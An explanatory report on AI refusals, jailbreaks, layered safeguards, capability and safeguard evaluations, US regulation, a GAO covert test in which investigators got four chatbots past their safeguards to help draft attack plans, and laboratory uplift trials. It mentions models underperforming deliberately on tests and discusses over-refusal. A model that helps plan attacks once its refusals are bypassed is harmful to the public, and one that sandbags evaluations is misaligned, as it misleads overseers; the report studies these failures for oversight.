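# When AI models answer hazardous technical questions: regulation, developers' duties and testing before release

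## How refusals work, why they fail and where regulation depends on them

A hazardous technical question is a request for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a toxic compound, what lets a virus spread more easily, how to set off an explosive charge or how to break into a computer network. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude can say a good deal about all of these because they run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it, including material on chemistry, microbiology and computer security. Developers therefore train their models to refuse, or decline to answer, questions they consider too dangerous. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop people misusing a model.

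Most people who ask such questions have good reasons. A pharmacology student, a poison-control doctor and a poisoner may all want to know how a nerve agent acts on the body. A company's security staff look for the same flaws in its network that an intruder would, often with the same tools. Specialists call such knowledge dual use because it can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists promises that the White House obtained from AI companies, including a promise to test their models' hacking ability while bearing in mind that this ability also has defensive uses and might belong in a product.

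The wording of a question rarely shows who is asking it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reports in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones and that no current system is immune to misuse. A developer could have its model decline everything near a sensitive subject, but the model would then refuse harmless requests from people such as students and doctors, a problem known as over-refusal.

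### How a model learns to decline

A model that has only been trained on raw text has no rule about which questions to refuse. Developers teach it to refuse in a later stage called post-training. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the usual method. Staff collect examples of the behaviour they want, including dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, and train the model to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, human raters or another AI system score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers write their rules down and have an AI system score answers against them, which scales better than human rating alone.

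Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse but leaves its underlying abilities as they were, so the dangerous knowledge is still there for anyone who finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful answers. Developers patch the jailbreaks they learn of, and attackers look for new ones. Each round of patching can also push the model further into over-refusal, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. Further training can easily remove the tendency to refuse, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them.

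Developers filter some hazardous material from training data, but for now they rely more on controlling how a model uses what it has learned. The biology that helps a model explain a vaccine overlaps with the biology that could help someone modify a pathogen, and a filter strict enough to remove the danger would also remove much of medicine and computer security. A model can also piece together what the filter removed from the harmless material that remains. Methods exist for deleting specific knowledge after training, but modest retraining may reverse the deletion.

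Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests by the intent they seem to show, which a user can hide. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes this fault in the company's own models. It gives the example of two requests to o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way, for exactly the same technical information about pyrotechnics. The model refused the request that hinted slightly more openly at harm and answered the other in full, although the information would have been equally dangerous in either case. With a method like this, a company's policy writers can either block a whole subject such as virology or accept that the model will give some dangerous answers.

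### Training on the answer

OpenAI's alternative, which it calls safe completions and built into GPT-5 in August 2025, is to judge the answer rather than the request. The test is whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for instance by giving step-by-step instructions or help with troubleshooting. The model learns to answer fully, answer in terms too general to act on, or decline with an explanation and a safer suggestion. It should still decline if a user announces an intention to hurt someone, even if the information itself is harmless.

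During training, a grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *r* = *h* × *s*. To use invented figures, a flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. A detailed and dangerous answer might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0. A general explanation that points the user to a professional standard might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore encourages as much help as the policy allows, and a refusal with useful alternatives gets a higher reward than a bare one.

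To test this, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, collected four answers to each from o3 and from GPT-5, and had an AI grader mark them. The share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, and GPT-5's safe answers were also more helpful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of the GPT-5 answers that the grader marked unsafe had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers.

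That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since GPT-5 was newer and more capable than o3 and differed from it in much besides safety training. The paper also compares two models that differed only in their safety training, and there the gains were smaller. Safe completions did better on dual-use prompts and about as well on the rest, though slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On the biology prompts safety did not improve, but helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated about 90% of GPT-5's answers on illicit topics as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. Because these prompts came from ordinary traffic, the results are much better evidence of how the model responds to the public than of how it would hold up against someone who spends a week trying to break it.

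### The layers around the model

Because refusals leak, developers surround the model with other safeguards. A request can meet the first of them before the user has typed anything.

With access checks, a developer may verify who a customer is, limit some features to certain groups, or release a new model to a few partners before the public. The version that matters most for dual-use knowledge is trusted access, in which vetted users, such as biologists or security researchers, get a model with fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of medical researchers who need to discuss the properties of pathogens for vaccine work. Access checks block people who will not or cannot identify themselves, and they reduce over-refusal because a developer can be strict with the public without shutting out specialists. They do little to stop a vetted user who turns out to be malicious,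 or an outsider who gets in through a vetted organisation with poor security. Legitimate researchers also have to give up some privacy.

The next safeguard is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that monitors the conversation and blocks requests or answers it scores as dangerous. Some developers instruct a general language model to look for harmful content, which is quick to set up but slow and expensive to run at scale. Others train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. A third option is a probe, which uses the main model's internal calculations instead of its text. Probes cost very little to run, but they usually need retraining for each new model and can make mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

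A classifier does not depend on the model's own refusal, so it can still catch a dangerous answer after a jailbreak has worked on the model. The Frontier Model Forum credits classifiers built by Anthropic, one of its members, with withstanding universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. However, a classifier judges only the text in front of it, so it can miss misuse that shows only over a longer stretch of activity. Somebody also has to set its sensitivity. A more sensitive classifier blocks more dangerous exchanges but also more harmless ones, which brings back the problem of over-refusal.

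Developers monitor accounts by searching logs for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, such as a customer who keeps testing the limits or suddenly connects from an unexpected country. They can then close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. By then, though, the model may already have given out the information, which cannot be taken back. Monitoring also requires storing conversations, which many users would rather companies did not do, and customers who handle classified material may need to go without detailed monitoring.

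In the last step, human reviewers look at what the automated systems have flagged. They handle ambiguous cases better than software does and are harder for attackers to fool, at least for now. But they are slow and can read only a small fraction of the traffic. Because they mostly see what has already been flagged, they also tend to miss what the automated systems miss.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts had, however, needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the findings, adds that protection varied from company to company. Better safeguards therefore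 make misuse slower and harder, but whether they do so enough depends on the other defences behind them.

### Two tests for two different questions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests which harmful tasks a model could help with if it had no safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. The cheapest is to compare a new model's scores on standard scientific tests with those of an older model that proved safe enough to release. Testers can also look for a particular skill that experts consider the bottleneck, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The most realistic and expensive approach simulates a long stretch of the harmful task, with safe substitutes for the dangerous parts, and compares novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary online resources. The uplift is how much better the group with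 the model does.

Refusals can make any of these tests understate what a model can do. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 out of 100 restricted questions in virology, but its refusal training makes it decline 75 of those 80, so it scores 5. A reader of that score would think the model knew little virology, yet one working jailbreak would bring back the other 75 answers. This is why the Frontier Model Forum warns that safety training can mask capabilities, and why some developers keep low-refusal versions of their models purely for testing. Testers also have to check whether a poor result comes from inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

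*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found that only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Microsoft's policy was one of the seven, yet it described its low-risk level for weapons of mass destruction as covering a model that "does not respond" to queries about them. Without the commitment to full testing, that description would also cover a model that is able to answer but refuses.

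For a while, US law was clearer about how to treat models with safeguards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) covered models that could seriously help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or enable powerful cyberattacks, even if the developer released them with safeguards against such use.

A safeguard evaluation assumes that a model has a dangerous ability and tests how well the measures around the model stop people from using it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer begin by stating what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, because safeguards that stop a casual attacker may not stop a well-funded group. The developer should then list its safeguards, including those that keep the others working over time, and gather evidence, partly from outsiders,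 that they work. It should also plan regular retesting before deciding whether the evidence and the retesting plan together are good enough.

How much it matters that a model's refusals are easy to bypass therefore depends on what the model can do. If it can tell an attacker nothing beyond what a search engine offers, a jailbreak gives the attacker very little. A low score on a capability test doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities if the test was measuring its refusals.

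### The two-step rule

Most company policies, and much of the law that grew out of them, combine the two tests in one rule. The developer first tests what the model could do. If the model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance, the developer must add stronger safeguards and show that they work before release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a two-stage system. Anthropic, OpenAI and others set their own thresholds for biological weapons but follow much the same sequence.

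Unreliable refusals matter most at the safeguard step. Below the capability threshold, a developer can tolerate them. Above it, the case for release depends on people being unable to use the model's dangerous capabilities, and a jailbreak is direct evidence that they can. As models improve, more of them cross the threshold, so more releases depend on safeguards alone. Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability will still hold next year, but evidence that its safeguards work can go out of date within a month of release if someone invents a new way around them.

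The AI Security Institute broke into every system it tried, so no developer could meet a standard that required safeguards never to fail. Developers instead make their case on the remaining risk, which depends on how much skill and time a successful attack takes, how many people have both, and how many of those people would want to attack. Some of these figures come from red-teaming and others from surveys of expert opinion, which are weaker evidence. The Frontier Model Forum says that what counts as acceptable depends on how the developer releases the model and on the wider risks at the time. In practice, the company that wants to release the model decides whether the risk is acceptable.

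The rule that developers should set risk thresholds and hold back models whose risks they cannot keep below them took shape in under a year. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered red-teaming for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and the publication of results, but set no thresholds and no duty to hold a model back. The first company policy with both followed in September, and Britain encouraged other companies to publish theirs before the AI safety summit it hosted that November, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Biden's order, signed on 30 October, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results and describe the measures they had taken in response. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 offers a voluntary review before release with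 no licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full rule became an international commitment in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to set thresholds, apply safeguards and, in the extreme, not release a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. Four more companies have signed since. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text.

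Developers' published safety policies leave many details unspecified. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, and METR found that all twelve included safeguards for release, nine set capability thresholds and nine gave conditions for halting a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that these documents name general measures, such as refusal training and the monitoring of requests and answers, but leave the specifics open. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded policies of this kind from twelve developers and found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted all of its rivals' best practices would have scored 54%, three times the median. California's SB 53 nonetheless builds on these policies by requiring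 large developers to write, publish and follow one, and to describe in it the thresholds they have chosen themselves.

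## The US government's covert test of four chatbots, 2026

Outsiders can learn more about a chatbot's safeguards by opening an account and testing them than by reading the company's published policy. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. All four chatbots resisted at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards on each. In under 12 hours with each chatbot, they obtained the material for an attack plan that GAO judged largely viable. GAO completed its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), on 16 October and released it on 18 November.

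### How GAO set up the test

GAO's work for Congress usually examines federal agencies. Kevin Walsh, who directs its IT and cybersecurity audits, said in a video interview that this study was a departure from that, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Maggie Hassan, a senator from New Hampshire and the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, requested the study to learn how someone could misuse commercially available AI in ways that threatened national security or damaged the economy.

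After talking to experts, GAO chose one scenario for each half of that question: a bombing with many victims, and an attack on the electrical grid that would hurt the economy. It used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most popular American platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), and randomly assigned two to each scenario. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators tested each platform once. The study therefore had four trials. Investigators used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

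GAO labelled the platforms A to D at random and did not publish which was which. It also withheld its prompts so that nobody could use the report to repeat the test. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Gemini, for example, helped with the bombing or with the grid, though they can be sure it gave hazardous answers.

The government already had another way of testing models. Developers often give its main testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, versions with reduced safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Testers can then see what a model can do. GAO's investigators used the public products, so they were testing the safeguards first of all.

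### What the investigators obtained

Across the four platforms, safeguards responded by refusing requests, deleting information and suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with techniques that GAO calls common. They wanted only one plan from each platform, so they didn't need a universal jailbreak.

All four platforms suggested a method and a location, and three also suggested when to act. The investigators checked the material by doing their own research, visiting sites and consulting specialists, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. Walsh said the specialists expected both kinds of attack to have a real effect.

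The plans also contained errors. One platform proposed a date that did not match the event it was meant to coincide with, and others gave inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). These errors could have caused an attacker who trusted them to fail, though anyone who checked in person, as GAO's staff did, would have found them. For safety, GAO changed some of its checks and left some instructions untested. "Largely viable" is therefore a judgement that the information would help someone plan. GAO did not claim that an attack would have succeeded, since that would depend on much else.

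GAO also did not claim that the chatbots had revealed any secrets. It wrote that many of the details were already on the internet, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO was worried that planning which could have taken weeks or months took hours, and that the chatbots could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. These claims about uplift rest on much less evidence than the finding about safeguards.

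According to the report, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault. Account monitoring therefore stopped none of the four attempts in time. The accounts may have looked harmless. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that its moderation varies by account type and that paid American accounts like GAO's are lower risk than free or foreign ones. Moderating by account type is a sensible way to reduce over-refusal, but an attacker in the United States can also pay for a subscription.

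### The companies' objections and GAO's replies

All four companies sent GAO written responses saying that their products had improved since the test. None disputed that a chatbot can be persuaded to give a harmful answer. Anthropic conceded that a determined tester could get one by lying about the purpose of a request, and added that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail. The companies' objections concerned what else the test had shown.

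Anthropic's main complaint was that GAO had no baseline. Nobody had tried to draw up the same plans with an ordinary search engine, so GAO could not say how much Claude or any other model had added. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. That reply is fair, because Hassan had asked how people could misuse these products, not how much they helped. But GAO's own statement about weeks or months becoming hours is a claim about a gain in speed.

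Anthropic also pointed out that four trials are too few for statistics and that platforms given different scenarios cannot be compared. GAO agreed with both criticisms and also accepted that the test captured a single point in time.

That last concession partly answers a third objection, that the test was out of date. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes a statement to ABC News in which an OpenAI spokesperson made the same point about ChatGPT and mentioned safety improvements in the GPT-6 family. The objection is true, but it would be true of almost any audit like this one. GAO tested the chatbots in the spring and published in November, by which time the companies had moved on to new models. If every new version invalidated earlier findings, no outside auditor working at this pace could produce a valid one.

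OpenAI went further and tried to show the improvement by giving a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses it had reviewed. The newer model generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives. It also refused the prompts that had led to three responses that OpenAI judged to fall short of its policies.

The replay is good evidence that those particular prompts work less well than they did, but weaker evidence about what would happen if GAO repeated its test. The investigators wrote their prompts for the older model and could adjust them when it refused. GPT-6 Astra would have refused differently, so they would have written different prompts. A test of the new safeguards would need a person who is free to adapt the prompts for the same 12 hours or longer.

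OpenAI's last objection was that the report did not consistently separate the information that came from ChatGPT from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The objection has some merit. According to MeriTalk, the investigators put the plans together from the platforms' answers but also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to the further detail in its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had eventually provided information that someone could use in an attack. This is enough to show that the safeguards failed, but not how good a plan the chatbot would have given someone with no experience.

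### Three bad answers in 325

If the three responses that OpenAI faulted were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the answers it reviewed broke its rules. Walsh described similar results from a developer he did not name. Its representatives had gone through more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told him that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh thought they were almost showing off their safeguards. But the investigators had still got what they wanted, and he concluded that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them.

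Both sides can be right, because developers measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, while an attacker needs only a few. If a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer to 1 in 100 hostile prompts, and the outcome of each prompt is independent, someone who tries 300 prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one such answer. A real attacker may do better by learning from each refusal. The average refusal rate is a reasonable guide to what happens to casual users, who give up, but a much weaker guide to what happens to persistent ones.

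A chatbot could also give a series of benign replies that each comply with its developer's policy but together help with a plan that no reviewer would have approved. GAO's published material does not show how much of each plan came from such replies. If much of it did, better refusals alone would not have solved the problem, and the developer would have needed safeguards that cover a whole conversation or an account's activity over several days.

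### What four trials can support

The test firmly supports the conclusion that, in spring 2026, the safeguards on the four most-used chatbots in the United States could not hold off a determined tester for 12 hours. The small sample does not weaken this conclusion, because one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and GAO succeeded on each platform.

They do weaken any estimate of how often safeguards fail. If four chatbots each resisted half of all such attempts, all four would still fail in one round of testing out of sixteen. GAO's result, in which all four failed, therefore makes a low failure rate unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a safeguard that always fails from one that fails most of the time. GAO also says that the time needed varies with the topic and the user's experience, so its 12 hours does not predict how long a novice would need.

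The test cannot show which chatbot is safest. The platforms are identified only by letter, and even if readers knew the names, they could not compare a platform that helped with a bombing with one that helped with an attack on the grid, because one subject may be better guarded or harder to plan for. Two platforms did share each scenario, but each was tested only once on it, so a difference between them could be due to luck or to how the conversation went.

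The test's most important limitation is that it cannot show how much the models helped. The failed safeguards matter little if the investigators could have got the same results with a search engine in 12 hours, but a great deal if that would have taken two months. GAO believes something close to the two-month case, which is plausible because these systems are good at collecting scattered facts and fitting them together, but nobody tested this.

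GAO could have measured the chatbots' uplift by using a control group. It could have recruited people with similar backgrounds, given half of them a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and set everyone the same task with the same time limit. Experts who did not know which plans came from which group could then have scored them. The uplift would have been the difference between the groups in scores and in hours. Researchers have run a controlled comparison like this with novices in a biology laboratory. It takes many more than four participants, because in a small group one skilled planner can make the group's tool look more useful than it is.

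A third group, using a model without its safeguards, would have shown how much the safeguards slowed the investigators down, which neither GAO nor the companies addressed. Perhaps the investigators took 12 hours to get what they could have gotten from an unguarded model in one. In that case the safeguards did some good even though they failed, because some attackers would have given up or made a mistake in the meantime.

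Cases of real misuse show that people with violent aims do turn to chatbots, but they also don't show what those people would have managed without them. ABC News notes that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model.

### The March 2026 test of ten chatbots

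CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ten chatbots eight months before GAO's report came out. Their researchers used the same scenarios with every chatbot, posing as teenagers who showed signs of distress and then asking about violence, targets and weapons. By their count, eight of the ten chatbots were typically willing to help, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

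All ten chatbots in this test faced the same scenarios, so the results give some indication of which did better, which GAO's cannot. The two tests also measured different failures. In this one, testers posing as teenagers gave the chatbots plenty of reason for concern, and most of the chatbots helped anyway. GAO's investigators met refusals and had to get around them. Noticing a troubled user and resisting a deceptive one are separate skills, so a chatbot can do well on this test and badly on GAO's, as Claude did.

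The March result is in one respect the more worrying of the two for a regulator, because many more people will ask a chatbot for help outright than will spend a day trying to get around its safeguards. A developer also has less excuse when its chatbot helps people who simply ask. But the campaigners and CNN, like GAO, did not measure how much the answers added to what a teenager could have found by searching.

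### Hassan's hearings and the call for testing before release

GAO usually ends a report with recommendations to the agencies it examined. This one has none because it examined private companies, which left the response to Congress. Walsh described what to do next as "almost a society or a civilization question".

Hassan is well placed to lead it, because the Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and she will then chair the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. On the day GAO released the report, she said that without legislation a major attack planned with AI was "a question of when – not if". She said the committee would give priority to legislation, and that one of its first hearings would deal with the risk that AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

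She has called for stronger safeguards before companies release their models, for regular updates and for companies to report illegal activity to the police. According to Homeland Security Newswire, she also raised the possibility of making tests before release mandatory. That would be a change, since the review set up by President Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. The committee already has one bill on the subject, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), which the Republican senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced in June. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess each year the threat from terrorists who use generative AI. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it by then.

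Mandatory testing would not by itself have prevented GAO's result. The chatbots whose safeguards failed in the spring had already been through tests of some kind. Google described its pre-launch requirements in its letter, and OpenAI says it tests its safeguards internally and with outside experts. A law could set a standard for those tests, specifying how long testers get, how skilled they must be, and how much they can extract before the company is barred from releasing the model. Hassan has not yet proposed such a standard.

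Her demand that companies report illegal activity addresses a different weakness. Homeland Security Newswire calls refusals a weak first lock and says most of the defences behind them are unfinished. A duty to report would strengthen one of those defences, but only if companies notice the activity in time to act on it. In GAO's test, the one company that suspended an account did so after the investigators had finished.

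## A laboratory trial with novices and the debate over dangerous-capability tests

GAO showed that a determined person can get hazardous answers out of a chatbot, but it had no control group, so it could not measure how much those answers helped. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran the largest public trial to include a control group, which tested novices in biology. It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and gave about half of them the leading AI models of the day. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the AI group was no more likely to finish the work. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

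### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners could use AI to learn the skills needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. They set five tasks that stood in for parts of that process and used only a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

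Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models, and then an independent statistician used a program to randomly assign 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube and read discussion forums, but the network blocked AI tools. The AI group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore evaluated dangerous capabilities and did not test whether safeguards would have worked.

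The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers also registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, was one of the two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but, according to the paper, no authority over the design.

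### What happened

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) finished the core sequence. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the data are compatible with a rate of about 1.6% to about 17% with AI.

The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap in the core tasks was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is weaker evidence because people may have dropped out for reasons related to the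 tools they had, and excluding them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. They pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make someone 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one.

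Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The trial may have found no effect because there was none or because it was too small to detect one. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that large. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

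Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose equivalence testing as a better way to support a claim of safety. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. The paper also argues that safety researchers should worry more about missing a real danger than about a false alarm, reversing the usual priority in behavioural science.

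They give a fivefold gain as an example of a worrying effect. Hong's upper limit of 2.62 is well below that, so the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices like these five times as likely to succeed, but poor evidence that the models did not double their chances. Whether the result is reassuring depends on which effect a policymaker is worried about.

Even so, the result surprised experts and forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a good record of predicting events. Their median guess was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the true figures, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their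 estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

The obvious explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, and a chatbot cannot do the physical work for a novice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warn against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They argue that people confuse expert judgement, which can take years to acquire, with basic technique, which a beginner can learn in weeks. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that the organisers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

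In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a step in assembling DNA that requires no manual skill, only choosing the right pieces and method on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed in the lab work.

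But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% rather than 21%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better models could remove that obstacle even if people's manual skills did not improve.

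### Novices at a computer

A study published in the same month as the laboratory trial got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, from eight sets of questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants either could use several AI models or had only the internet. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one longer task under a single condition.

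Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

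The study also bears on refusals, because participants used models with their safeguards in place. Of those with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards hardly hindered misuse, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. AI software produced it by searching participants' written comments for signs of trouble, so it counts people who did not complain. The participants were also answering test questions, many of which a model might reasonably answer for anyone. Refusals did interfere with one of the longer exercises. The safest reading is that people doing dual-use biology on these models in 2025 seldom met a barrier they thought worth mentioning.

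### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference lies mainly in what people had to do. One study required only a correct written answer. In the laboratory, participants also had to find the right materials, carry out the steps without contaminating anything, notice when something had gone wrong and repeat the work over several days. A mistake at any stage could ruin the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

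The exception among Zhang's eight sets suggests a further reason, which is that the uplift a study finds can depend on what the control group starts with. In that exercise, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people without AI scored 58%, while those with AI scored 53%. The usual advantage of AI may have disappeared because the models' main contribution would have been to find and explain the knowledge in that paper, although an error in the instructions and some refusals make the comparison less clear.

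Neither study shows what a skilled user could get out of the models. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models averaged 49% and novices using them averaged 25%. Hong's participants also had trouble getting good answers from the models, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

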